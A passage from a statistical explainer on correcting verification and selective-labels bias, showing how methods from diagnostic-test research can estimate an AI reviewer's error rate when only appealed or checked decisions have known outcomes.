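Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

The naive method uses only the 115 patients who had a biopsy. Of the 55 with cancer, 50 had an abnormal scan, so the sensitivity seems to be 91%. Of the 60 without cancer, 35 had a normal scan, so the specificity seems to be 58%.

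Begg and Greenes's correction estimates what biopsies would have shown for everyone. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with an abnormal scan had cancer (50 of 75), so about 67 of all 100 probably did. One eighth of those with a normal scan had it (5 of 40), which makes 50 of all 400. The corrected figures are

sensitivity = 67 / (67 + 50) = 57%

specificity = 350 / (350 + 33) = 91%

Correcting for the missing checks lowers the estimated share of cancers that the scan catches from nearly all to just over half. It also lowers the estimated false alarm rate from high to low.

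The size of the distortion follows a rule much like the odds formula for overturn rates. Let k be the share of positives that get checked divided by the share of negatives that do, here 75% / 10% = 7.5. If only the test result affects who gets checked, the naive method multiplies the true odds of sensitivity by k and divides the true odds of specificity by k. In the example, the odds of sensitivity rise from 1.33 to 10, and the odds of specificity fall from 10.5 to 1.4. The naive method therefore overstates sensitivity and understates specificity whenever positives are checked at a higher rate than negatives.

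### The same sums for an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer's flags can take the place of the scan. Suppose a model screens 10,000 expense claims and flags 1,000 as improper. Staff investigate most of the flagged claims and a few of the others:

| Model's decision | Claims | Investigated | Improper | Proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 800 | 600 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 180 | 6 | 174 |

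Among the investigated claims alone, the model catches 600 of 606 improper claims, a sensitivity of 99%, and clears 174 of 374 proper ones, a specificity of 47%. Scaling up each row gives 750 improper claims among those flagged and 300 among the rest. The corrected sensitivity is 750 / 1,050, or 71%, and the corrected specificity is 97%. A company that believed the uncorrected figures might make the model flag fewer claims to reduce false alarms, when the bigger problem is the improper claims it misses.

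Verification bias often affects researchers who use algorithms to find patients with a disease in health records. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, describe an algorithm that flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Reviewers read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged records and find the disease in 49 of the flagged records and 3 of the unflagged ones. Sensitivity is 94% when calculated from the reviewed records alone but 62% after correction, because each unflagged record in the sample represents 20 patients and each flagged record only two.

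Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, simulated 162 studies with different settings, in which reviewers checked every flagged patient and a random sample of the others. Ignoring the sampling made sensitivity 13 percentage points too high and specificity 38 points too low on average. Weighting the sample properly removed almost all of the bias.

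The correction needs some checks in both rows. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes 221 men who had negative results on all three screening tests for prostate cancer, only one of whom had a biopsy. The correction applies his result to the other 220, so it assumes that either all of them or none of them had significant cancer. With appeals, the row for approvals usually has no checks.

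### Weighting by the chance of a check

So far, the chance of a check has depended only on the flag. Suppose that staff also look harder at large claims, so that the 180 checks on unflagged claims divide like this:

| Unflagged claims | Number | Checked | Found improper | Weight | Estimated improper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Small | 8,000 | 80 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

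*Inverse probability weighting* counts each checked case 1/π times, where π is the probability that a case like it is checked. Staff checked 10% of the large claims and 1% of the small ones, so each checked large claim counts as 10 and each checked small claim as 100. The estimated number of missed improper claims falls from 300 to 150, and the model's estimated sensitivity rises from 71% to 750 / 900, or 83%. The earlier estimate was too low because staff checked large claims at a higher rate, and large claims were more often improper.

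With only two groups, this is the same as applying Begg and Greenes's correction to each group. When many facts affect who gets checked, some combinations of facts have very few cases, so evaluators use a statistical model to estimate π for each case. *Clinical factors associated with CT-confirmed pneumonia in febrile patients* applies this method to patients with a fever. Patients who had a chest scan were older and had more inflammation in their blood than those who didn't, so analyzing only the scanned patients could have led to wrong conclusions about what predicts pneumonia.

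### Filling in the missing labels

*Multiple imputation* models which decisions are wrong instead of which ones get checked. In the expense example, the checked cases suggest that 5% of large unflagged claims and 1.25% of small ones are improper. A computer uses those probabilities to randomly label each unchecked claim as proper or improper, then calculates the sensitivity as if all the labels were real. It repeats this many times and averages the results. Because the 1.25% comes from only 80 checks, a sound procedure also varies the percentages between rounds.

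The repetition shows how much uncertainty the missing labels add. If there are m completed copies of the data, the variance of the final estimate is

average variance within a copy + (1 + 1/m) × variance between copies

Filling in each gap just once would leave out the second term and make the estimate look too precise.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) tests such corrections on data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 of whom also had the reference test for blocked arteries. The scan's estimated sensitivity was 97.5% without correction, 80.3% with imputation using 85 completed copies of the data, and 81.9% with Begg and Greenes's correction.

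### Two chances to be right

Weighting gives the wrong answer if the model of checking is wrong, and imputation does if the model of outcomes is wrong. A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two and needs only one of them to be right. Let ρ be the predicted chance that a decision is wrong, let Y be 1 if it is wrong, and let D be 1 if somebody checked it. Each case then counts as

ρ + D × (Y − ρ) / π

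An unchecked case counts as its prediction, ρ. A checked case also adds the gap between the verdict and the prediction, scaled up to stand for similar cases that nobody checked. (Prediction-powered inference, a newer method for evaluating AI graders, has the same structure.)

The unflagged expense claims show how one model can make up for errors in the other. A good model of outcomes would predict that 5% of large claims and 1.25% of small ones are improper, and a poor one might predict 2% for both. A good model of checking would put the chance of a check at 10% for large claims and 1% for small ones, and a poor one would put it at 2% for both.

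| Model of checking | Model of outcomes | Sum of predictions | Adjustment for large claims | Adjustment for small claims | Estimated improper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | 180 | +30 | −60 | 150 |
| Poor | Good | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Poor | Poor | 180 | +150 | −30 | 300 |

The estimate is still 150 if either model is right, but if both are wrong it goes back to 300, the figure we got by ignoring the size of the claims. Alonzo and Pepe recommended this approach in 2005 after finding that it stayed unbiased when one of the models was wrong. But neither model can use a fact that nobody recorded, so having a second model doesn't help when the log is missing information.

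### What to record when the decision is made

The methods need different information:

| Method | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| Begg-Greenes | The reviewer's decision on every case, whether anyone checked it, and the verdict if so |
| Inverse probability weighting | The same, plus whatever affected the chance of a check |
| Multiple imputation | The same as Begg-Greenes, plus whatever helps predict which decisions are wrong, including anything that also affected the chance of a check |
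| Doubly robust estimation | Everything in the rows above |

The most important facts are those that affect both how likely a decision is to be checked and how likely it is to be wrong. For appeals against an AI reviewer, these might include the amount at stake, the reviewer's stated reason and confidence, the difficulty of the case, and whether a doctor or lawyer is helping the person.

The log has to record these facts for every case when the decision is made. Details that come out during an appeal exist only for the people who appealed, so they can't be used to compare those people with everyone else. A confidence score may also be impossible to recover once the developer has updated the model. If staff use a lottery to choose which cases to check, they should record each case's chance of selection so that nobody has to estimate π.

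### When the checks find few misses

Even if the log is complete, a corrected estimate can be far from the truth when only a handful of checks turn up a missed case. Cronin and Vickers show this by changing the number of cancers among the 40 patients who had a biopsy after a normal scan:

| Cancers found after a normal scan | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected sensitivity | 57% | 63% | 69% | 77% | 87% | 100% |

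In a study of 500 people, one patient's biopsy can change the result by 13 points. The expense example depends just as heavily on one case, because one small improper claim represents 100. If staff had not happened to check that claim, the model's estimated sensitivity would have been 94% instead of 83%.

Cronin and Vickers examined how much this matters in a larger, simulated study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. They scored the test by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The true AUC was 0.75, and guessing would give 0.5. Each person's chance of being checked depended only on their test score, as the correction requires.

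| People checked | Where the checks fell | Middle 95% of AUC estimates | How often the 95% interval contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everyone | 0.73 to 0.77 | 95% |
| 10% | Mostly high scores | 0.58 to 0.86 | 77% |
| 10% | Spread fairly evenly | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost none among low scores | 0.55 to 0.82 | 67% |

The corrected estimates were about right on average, but any one of them could make a mediocre test look excellent or nearly useless. About 500 checks spread across all scores gave better estimates than 3,000 checks that left out the low scores. Similarly, investigating more of the cases an AI reviewer flagged is a poor substitute for looking at some that it let through.

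When a study finds few missed cases, one more can change the corrected sensitivity substantially. Cronin and Vickers discuss a cervical cancer test that other researchers had tried on 435 women, of whom 122 had the reference examination. The corrected sensitivity was reported as 100% because the examinations found no cases that the test had missed. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. A heart study with 32 missed cases was fairly stable. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

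The usual margins of error can understate the uncertainty. Bootstrapping, for example, estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data, so if the data contain no missed cases, the new samples won't either. A formula in Tang and colleagues gives a more realistic limit on the number of missed cases when the checked cases are a random sample. If biopsies of a random 40 of the 400 patients with a normal scan had found no cancer, there could still have been as many as 33 missed cancers. If we take the 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans as given, the sensitivity could have been as low as 67%.

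Even a random sample can contain too few missed cases to estimate sensitivity precisely. Tang and colleagues tested their method on an algorithm for detecting recurrent breast cancer, using 2,503 patients whose records they had read in full. The algorithm caught 63% of the cancers that came back within three years. When they simulated reading only 125 randomly chosen unflagged records, the samples contained about two missed cases on average, and 95% of the sensitivity estimates fell between 45% and 87%.

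### The dispute over which method is biased

For a few years, it seemed that Begg and Greenes's correction might be badly wrong. In *Multiple Imputation for Correcting Verification Bias*, Harel and Zhou (2005) applied the correction and multiple imputation to a breast cancer test that shines light through the breast. The correction gave a sensitivity of 28%, while five versions of multiple imputation gave about 71%. They concluded that the older method greatly underestimated the sensitivity.

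A gap that wide should have raised suspicion, because both methods make the same assumption about the unchecked patients. The sensitivity is easy to recalculate from their data. Of 67 women with a positive test, 37 had the reference test, and 26 of those had cancer. Of 833 with a negative test, 51 had the reference test, and 7 of those had cancer. Applying these cancer rates to everyone in each group gives about 47 cancers among the positives and 114 among the negatives, so the sensitivity is 47 / 161, or 29%.

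De Groot, Janssen and colleagues (2008), in *Multiple imputation to correct for partial verification bias revisited*, showed that the two methods give similar results and that the reported difference came from a computational error. Harel and Zhou (2008) explained in *Correction* that a typo had made their code add up columns instead of rows. The 71% was really the share of women with a positive test who had cancer. Among those checked, that share was 26 / 37, or 70%. With the typo fixed, imputation gave a sensitivity of 29% to 30%.

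Harel and Zhou stood by their conclusions, saying the typo didn't affect the simulations behind them. The simulation results are more mixed than those conclusions suggest. In the first set, with 50 to 200 patients, Begg and Greenes's estimates of sensitivity were closer to the truth on average than imputation's, but their 95% intervals missed the true value far too often. In the second set, which imitated the breast cancer study, the true sensitivity was 30%. With 900 patients, Begg and Greenes's estimates were 64% too high on average, compared with 22% to 23% for imputation.

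The second result looks like the small-numbers problem again. With the settings Harel and Zhou chose, a study of 900 patients would contain about 19 missed cancers, and the reference test would find only one of them on average. In many simulated studies it would find none, which makes the corrected sensitivity 100%. Imputation probably did better because its starting assumptions keep the estimated rate of missed cancers above zero.

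Other data support the view that the methods usually agree. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the sensitivity of a needle test for breast cancer falls from 97% to 86% with Begg and Greenes's correction and to 87% with imputation. Alonzo reports that a later comparison also found similar results when the reasons for checking were simple, and recommended imputation when they were complex or unknown. Imputation can use many recorded facts at once, which helps when the reasons are complex, but it can't correct for reasons that are missing from the record.

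### The assumption they share

All these methods assume that labels are missing at random, meaning that among cases with the same recorded facts, checked and unchecked ones are wrong equally often. The challenge ratio R must therefore be 1 within every such group. R can still be high overall, as long as the recorded facts account for the difference.

Doctors' referrals may come close to meeting this condition, because doctors don't know who has the disease and decide whom to send for a biopsy from test results, age and symptoms, most of which are in the patient's file. But a study has to collect and use those details. Alonzo describes a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had a heart scan. Only 28 of the 407 with a normal scan went on to the reference test, and 15 of them had coronary disease. The correction assumes that the same proportion, 54%, of all patients with a normal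 scan had the disease, which lowers the scan's estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24%. If doctors had picked the 28 because they looked especially unwell, and only 10% of the unchecked patients with normal scans had the disease, the sensitivity would be about 57%.

The data can't show which figure is right, since nobody knows the outcomes for the unchecked patients. Relaxing the assumption can change the answer considerably. In Arifin and Yusof's heart data, a model that allows the chance of a check to depend on the disease itself puts the sensitivity at 71%, about ten points below the other two corrections, though such methods need assumptions of their own. When Tang and colleagues introduced even a mild dependence, making the odds of a check 20% higher for patients who had the disease than for similar patients who didn't, their estimates became more biased and their margins of error less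 reliable.

With appeals, the dependence is rarely mild. In the earlier example, patients appealed 40% of wrong denials and 2% of right ones, and 20 of 39 appeals succeeded. If the log had no information to distinguish one denial from another, every method here would produce an estimate of about 513 wrong denials out of 1,000, when the true number was 50.

Recorded facts can remove part of this error. In the baseball example, suppose again that 80% of calls are obvious and correct, and that the log records which ones. Applying the 54% overturn rate only to the close calls gives an overall error rate of 10.8%. This is much closer to the 7.2% that cameras found, but still 50% too high, because players can partly tell which close calls are wrong and challenge those more often.

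Some decisions to appeal depend only on information in the record. If a hospital's billing office contests every denial above $5,000 and no others, the appealed denials are a fair guide to other denials above $5,000, but not to smaller ones. But when a patient appeals because she knows that the insurer misread her case, her decision depends on whether the denial was correct, which is what the evaluator is trying to estimate. Another patient with an identical file and a correct denial would not have had that reason to appeal.

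## Estimating accuracy when the choice to challenge depends on the error

When patients appeal because they know their denial was a mistake, an evaluator can't determine the error rate from the appeals alone. The evaluator also needs either an assumption about the patients who didn't appeal or an event that changed who did. Assuming only that the appeal verdicts are correct gives upper and lower bounds on the error rate, which may be 90 percentage points apart. Stronger assumptions narrow that range, but if they are false, the range may miss the true error rate.

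### Trying a range of values for R

The simplest approach is to choose a range of plausible values for the challenge ratio, R, and work out the error rate for each. Rearranging the odds formula gives

e / (1 − e) = [o / (1 − o)] / R

Suppose a model denies 1,000 requests, 100 patients appeal, and 60 of them win. The supplier has promised that no more than 10% of denials will be wrong. The odds of reversal are 60/40, or 1.5, so the possibilities include these:

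| R | Error rate for denials | Share of wrong denials appealed | Share of the 900 unappealed denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 43% | 14% | 41% |
| 5 | 23% | 26% | 19% |
| 10 | 13% | 46% | 8% |
| 13.5 | 10% | 60% | 4% |
| 20 | 7% | 86% | 1% |
| 23.5 | 6% | 100% | 0% |

R can't be higher than 23.5, because the model would then have made fewer than the 60 mistakes that the appeals have already found.

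The number to report is the value of R at which the conclusion changes, which here is 1.5 / (10/90), or 13.5. The supplier has kept its promise if R is at least 13.5 and broken it otherwise. The estimates for baseball and insurance ranged from about 4 to 27, so they don't show whether the supplier kept its promise.

The other columns turn R into claims that are easier to judge. The supplier is right only if at least 60% of patients with a wrong denial appealed. In the federal inspectors' random sample of Medicare Advantage denials, at most 21% of such patients appealed within three months. Unless appealing is much easier in this case, the promise looks doubtful. If the supplier had promised 30% instead of 10%, the conclusion would change at an R of 3.5, and the promise would be more plausible.

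The right range for R also depends on how finely the evaluator has grouped the cases. In the baseball example, R fell from 15 to 2 when the obvious calls were excluded. An evaluator who has separated easy denials from hard ones should therefore use lower values within each group.

The evaluator could also give each value of R a probability, as in a Bayesian method for medical tests that Alonzo describes. If R is equally likely to be 5, 10 or 20, the average error rate in the example is 14%. But all three values fit the appeals perfectly, so the 14% mostly reflects the evaluator's opinion about R.

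### The same analysis for medical tests

Medical researchers also have a version of R. In 1993, Zhou extended Begg and Greenes's correction by adding a ratio for each test result. The ratio is the chance that doctors check a sick patient with that result, divided by the chance that they check a healthy patient with the same result.

In the study of emergency patients with chest pain, the heart scan's corrected sensitivity depended heavily on this ratio. It was 24% with a ratio of 1. If, among patients with a normal scan, doctors were five times as likely to check sick patients as healthy ones, the sensitivity was 47%. If they were ten times as likely, it was 62%. These figures keep the ratio for abnormal scans at 1. Alonzo warns that the ratios are usually unknown and may be hard to estimate.

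Kosinski and Barnhart avoided choosing a ratio in *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (2003). Their method fills in the missing results in every possible way. In the chest-pain study, 30 patients with an abnormal scan and 379 with a normal one went unchecked. If x of the 30 and y of the 379 had the disease, then

sensitivity = (43 + x) / (58 + x + y)

specificity = (392 − y) / (429 − x − y)

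Each choice of x and y gives one pair of values for sensitivity and specificity. Kosinski and Barnhart call the set of all these pairs the *test ignorance region*. Here, sensitivity can be anywhere from 10% to 83% and specificity from 26% to 98%.

Those ranges are wide, but not every combination within them is possible. Among the checked patients alone, the sensitivity is 74% and the specificity is 65%. For the sensitivity to be 74% among all patients, no more than about 10 of the 379 unchecked patients with a normal scan can have had the disease, and the specificity must then be at least 91%. The two uncorrected figures therefore cannot both be right, whatever the truth about the unchecked patients. An evaluator could check whether an AI reviewer's reported sensitivity and specificity are possible together in the same way, before debating assumptions about the unchecked cases.

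### Limiting how different the hidden cases can be

R describes how people choose what to challenge. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, prefer to put limits on the hidden outcomes themselves because, they argue, it can be hard to reason about how unrecorded facts influenced the past choices of judges, doctors or loan applicants.

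In one version of their method, the evaluator assumes that the hidden cases go wrong at some multiple of the rate for visible cases with the same recorded facts, and sets a highest and lowest value for that multiple. For appeals, if g is the error rate among unchallenged decisions divided by the overturn rate, then

e = q × o + (1 − q) × g × o

In the example with 100 appeals, the supplier keeps its promise only if g is at most 0.074. That means no more than about 4% of unappealed denials can be wrong, compared with 60% of appealed ones.

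Rambachan and colleagues tried their method on 372,346 personal loan applications from an Australian bank. The bank could observe defaults only for the applications that led to loans, about a third of the total. Among these, a credit score's average squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with higher incomes. The gap could disappear among all applicants only if those without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar people with loans. The bank's staff may have a view on whether that is plausible, even if they could not estimate the number directly.

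For appeals, the multiples may need to be much more extreme. In baseball, about 54% of challenged calls were wrong, compared with only 6% of unchallenged ones. That is a ninefold difference, so a limit of two or three borrowed from a study of lending would have excluded the true multiple.

Rambachan and colleagues also show how to use a *proxy*, an outcome that is available for every case and related to the missing one. For a mortgage, it might be whether the applicant defaulted on a credit card. For the 1,000 denials, it could be an automatic comparison with the coverage rules. If the comparison agrees with 95% of appeal verdicts and marks 8% of the unappealed denials as wrong, then between 3% and 13% of the unappealed denials are actually wrong. Adding the 60 reversals gives an error rate of 8.7% to 17.7% for all denials.

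This assumes that the comparison is as reliable for unappealed denials as for appealed ones. If patients tend to appeal when their file is misleading, the comparison may be less reliable on appeals than on the rest, and the range would be wider than necessary. If patients with misleading files often don't appeal, the range could exclude the true value.

### Changing how many people challenge

Better evidence comes from an event that makes people more or less likely to challenge a decision but has no effect on whether the decision was right. This could be a fee change, a longer deadline, or a reminder sent to randomly chosen people. Economists call such an event an *instrumental variable*.

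Suppose an insurer sends a reminder about the right to appeal to a random half of the people it has denied:

| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| People who challenge | 10% | 30% |
| Challenges that succeed | 60% | 35% |
| Denials reversed, as a share of all denials | 6% | 10.5% |

The overturn rate is much lower in the second group, but the denials are equally good in both, because a lottery decided who got the reminder. The reminder led an extra 20% of people to challenge and produced reversals for an extra 4.5%. The extra challengers therefore won 4.5 / 20, or 22.5%, of their cases. If q₀ and o₀ are the rates without a reminder and q₁ and o₁ are the rates with one, the general formula is

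success rate of extra challengers = (q₁ × o₁ − q₀ × o₀) / (q₁ − q₀)

At least 10.5% of all denials were wrong, since that share was reversed in the reminder group. In that group, 70% of denials went unchallenged. If these were wrong no more often than the extra challengers' denials, 22.5% of which were reversed, they add at most 70% × 22.5%, or about 16 points, which puts the error rate for all denials between 10.5% and about 26%. Without that assumption, the reminder group alone gives an upper bound of 80.5%, because all the unchallenged denials could be wrong.

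A stronger push narrows the range further. Suppose a third random group gets the reminder and a button that files the appeal. In this group, 50% challenge and 26% of those win, so 13% of denials are reversed. The newest challengers won only 12.5% of their cases, so by the same reasoning, the error rate is between 13% and 19%.

The cost rule predicts this fall in success rates, since making challenges easier brings in weaker cases. In *My Taxes Are Too Darn High*, a study of American property taxes, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025) found that both the expected savings and the trouble of filing affect whether households protest. Making filing easier is more useful for estimating accuracy. Expected savings are a poor outside influence because they increase with the error in the tax bill.

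### When a reminder gives the wrong answer

A reminder can affect more than the decision to challenge. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, in which the push to challenge was an AI chatbot that helped homeowners with property tax appeals. Access to the chatbot raised the share that filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%.

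We could not put that increase directly into the formula. The chatbot seems to have helped people evaluate information and act on it, so it may also have improved appeals that they would have filed anyway. Some of the extra filers might otherwise have hired an agent, in which case they weren't new challengers.

The first problem would distort the insurance example too if the reminder included advice that raised the original challengers' success rate from 60% to 75%. That increase would account for 1.5 of the 4.5 percentage points of extra reversals, so the extra challengers' success rate would be 15%, not 22.5%. A reminder that only states the deadline is less likely to cause this error.

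A reminder must also not discourage anyone from appealing. If it mentioned a fee that some people hadn't known about, they might not appeal when they otherwise would have. The difference between the two groups would then combine people who appealed because of the reminder with people who decided not to because of it, and the 22.5% would not describe either set of people.

The upper bound of 26% depends on an assumption about people who never challenge, which fails if the obstacles are greatest for the people with the most wrong decisions. This may be the case with property taxes. According to *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* (Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon, 2024), minority homeowners in the United States carry a disproportionate tax burden but are less likely to appeal. A survey experiment in Indiana suggested that lack of information and perceived discrimination contribute to the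 difference. A reminder might mainly reach homeowners who already trust the system. In the insurance example, if 40% of the people who never challenge had a wrong denial, the error rate would be 38.5%, well above the upper bound.

The assumption also fails if the worst mistakes are the hardest to notice, for example because the model's explanation is convincing. Reminders can't help with approvals, which almost nobody wants to challenge.

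Surveys also depend on who chooses to take part, and they offer a rare chance to test this approach against the truth. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) randomly varied the incentives for answering questions about work, and they had administrative records for the full population. People who took part differed greatly from those who didn't, even after correcting for recorded characteristics. Several existing corrections gave either wide ranges or estimates far from the truth. A model that allowed for two hidden differences in how people decide whether to take part gave narrower ranges and came closer to the truth.

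That result is encouraging for random reminders, but it is also a reason not to rank everyone on a single scale from eager to reluctant to appeal. One patient may not appeal because she never opened the denial letter, and another because she read it and thought she would lose. The first patient's denial is much more likely to be wrong than the second's.

An evaluator who can't run a lottery may still learn from a change in the rules. If an insurer extends its appeal deadline from 30 days to 60, the people who appeal in the second month are the extra challengers, although some of them might have appealed in the first month under the old deadline. Before-and-after comparisons are also less reliable than a lottery because the model or the mix of requests may have changed at the same time. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes a related correction for surveys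 that needs only respondents' data and no randomised incentives.

### Selection models

A selection model goes further and produces a single estimate. The economist James Heckman published the best-known version in 1979. It has one equation for whether an outcome is visible and another for the outcome itself:

challenge: D = 1 if a + b × Z + v > 0

outcome: Y = c × X + u, seen only if D = 1

Z contains whatever affects the decision to challenge, including any reminder, and X contains the recorded facts that affect the outcome. The terms u and v stand for everything unrecorded. Their correlation, ρ, is positive if people are more likely to challenge when Y is high for unrecorded reasons.

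Heckman's version suits outcomes that are amounts, such as the number of marks by which an AI grader was too harsh. If u and v follow a joint normal distribution and v has a standard deviation of 1, the average outcome among challenged cases is

c × X + ρ × σ × φ(a + b × Z) / Φ(a + b × Z)

Here σ is the standard deviation of u, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The second term is the selection bias, which the evaluator can estimate and subtract to recover the average for everybody.

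When the outcome is simply right or wrong, the second equation becomes

outcome: Y = 1 (wrong) if c × X + u > 0

The insurance example shows why the model needs an outside influence. If we leave out the recorded facts for simplicity, c is a constant. Without the reminder, the evaluator has only two numbers, a challenge rate of 10% and an overturn rate of 60%, from which to estimate three unknowns, a, c and ρ. Values of 0, 0.3 and 0.9 for ρ all fit the data perfectly, but they imply error rates of 60%, 39% and 8%, respectively.

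The reminder adds two more numbers, 30% and 35%, but only one more unknown, b, so there is now a single solution, with ρ at about 0.77 and an error rate of about 12%.

Even this figure depends partly on the normal curve. It implies that only about 2.5% of the people who never challenged had a wrong denial, and nobody saw a verdict for any of them. The model gets the 2.5% by extending the fall from 60% to 22.5% along a normal curve. If the error rate instead levelled off at 15%, the same four numbers would fit just as well, and 21% of all denials would be wrong. The range of 10.5% to 26% is a better summary of the experiment.

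Software will often produce an estimate even without a reminder or other outside influence on the choice to challenge, provided the log has enough recorded facts. But if the same facts appear in both equations, only the slight curvature of φ / Φ separates their effect on the outcome from the selection bias. That ratio is close to a straight line over much of its range, so a small change in the assumed distribution can change the estimate substantially.

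Kosinski and Barnhart's regression model for medical tests has the same weakness. It has three parts: the chance that a patient has the disease, the chance of a positive test given the disease, and the chance of a check given the test result and the disease. If the disease has no effect in the third part, labels are missing at random. Ulichney and Coston say that observed data can't directly test this assumption. Alonzo notes that a standard statistical test can examine it in the regression model, but that test relies on the mathematical form the model assumes for each part. If the test rejects the assumption, doctors may have picked out the sick patients to check, or one of the assumed forms may simply be wrong.

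### Learning from lenient decision-makers

Research on bail produced another way to use differences between decision-makers. A judge considering bail must predict whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. An algorithm that predicts the same thing has labels only for defendants whom judges released.

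Lakkaraju and co-authors named the selective-labels problem in 2017 and proposed starting with the most lenient judges, whose decisions hide the fewest outcomes. Suppose courts assign cases to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 15 of those released miss court. The algorithm ranks the 90 by risk and would jail the riskiest 20. Of the remaining 70, 7 miss court. If a stricter judge releases 70 of 100 comparable defendants and 11 miss court, the algorithm has done better at the same release rate.

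The comparison works because the algorithm releases only people the lenient judge also released, so their outcomes are known. But the comparison keeps the other 10 defendants in jail, and an algorithm working alone might have released some of them. Rambachan and colleagues point out that the method therefore gives one value from the range the data allow.

In their 2018 study of bail, Kleinberg and co-authors also used the random assignment of judges. They had to fill in outcomes for jailed defendants, so they recalculated their results under different assumptions about how much more often those defendants would have missed court than similar people who were released. This was an early form of the limits that Rambachan and colleagues later generalized.

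An evaluator of an AI reviewer could look for someone who challenges almost all of its decisions, the equivalent of a lenient judge. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns denied patients to staff who handle appeals. One staff member appeals 80% of denials and wins 15% of those appeals, so between 12% and 32% of denials are wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones are. A colleague who appeals 10% and wins 60% of those appeals would narrow the range only to 6% to 96%. Rambachan and colleagues show how to combine such ranges by taking the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. Both staff members must be equally good at arguing a case, or the appeal results will reflect their skill as well as the model's mistakes.

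### Bounds and failures in recent work

Several papers from 2026 examine how model comparisons change when the hidden cases differ from the visible ones. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) studies a model's largest errors, such as the average of its worst 5%. The method limits how far the odds of an outcome can differ between hidden and visible cases with the same recorded facts, then finds the best and worst results this limit allows.

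In one experiment, Mansouri took loans whose outcomes were all known and hid about 55% of them, so that the odds of default differed by a factor of up to three. Mansouri then compared three models in pairs, using two definitions of the worst errors, across 20 repetitions. An evaluator who assumed no hidden difference would have ranked all 120 pairs and got 16 wrong. Given the correct limit of three, the method correctly ranked 37 of the 60 pairs for the worst 5% of errors and left the other 23 undecided, but nobody would know the correct limit in practice.

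Mansouri also looked at 390,644 loan applications from 2012, of which 53,367 had led to loans with known outcomes. Among those loans, large errors were smallest for the model that gave extra weight to defaults. When the analysis included rejected applicants, two of the three pairwise rankings of the models reversed, even assuming that accepted and rejected applicants differed only in the recorded facts. This finding is less secure than the experiment because nearly half of the applicants had credit scores below 660 and no one with such a score had received a loan, so their estimated outcomes are extrapolations.

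A model trained on selective labels can also learn patterns that fail on unlabeled cases. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) which patients would need a stent or bypass surgery. The models learned from patients who had an invasive heart test, and on such patients their AUC was 0.74 to 0.77. Among patients who had no such test, the models' AUC for predicting death or serious heart trouble within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing.

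Schubert and colleagues explain this with the odds formula. Doctors rarely order an invasive test for someone with a normal ECG unless other signs are alarming. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with serious disease, and a model may learn to treat it as a danger sign. Among untested patients the selection works in the opposite direction:

odds of error among unchallenged decisions = e / (1 − e) × (1 − w) / (1 − r)

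The formula is written here for challenges, where w is the chance that people challenge a wrong decision and r is the chance that they challenge a right one. In the earlier example, where 51% of appealed denials were wrong, it gives an error rate of only 3% for denials that were not appealed.

Part of the drop in the ECG models' performance may come from the change in outcome, since needing a stent is not the same as having a heart attack within a month. But models trained on heart attacks visible on an ECG still scored 0.68 to 0.71 among untested patients, which supports the explanation. An evaluator takes a risk by training a model on appeal verdicts and using it to guess which unappealed denials were wrong. Patients may appeal a denial that looks sound on file only when they know of a mistake the file doesn't show. The model could then learn that sound-looking denials are likely to be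 wrong.

*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) bounds a model's loss when the evaluator has full information about some reasons for selection, such as income, and only summary figures for others. The method reweights the data using the fully recorded reasons and assumes the worst case for the rest. If 70% of appealed denials were wrong when the patient had a lawyer and 40% when the patient didn't, and the evaluator didn't know which of the patients who never appealed had lawyers, the upper bound would be 70% for everyone. The bound came close to the true loss in tests on medical data. But it assumes that these reasons together explain selection completely, so it can fail when patients appeal because they know the decision was wrong.

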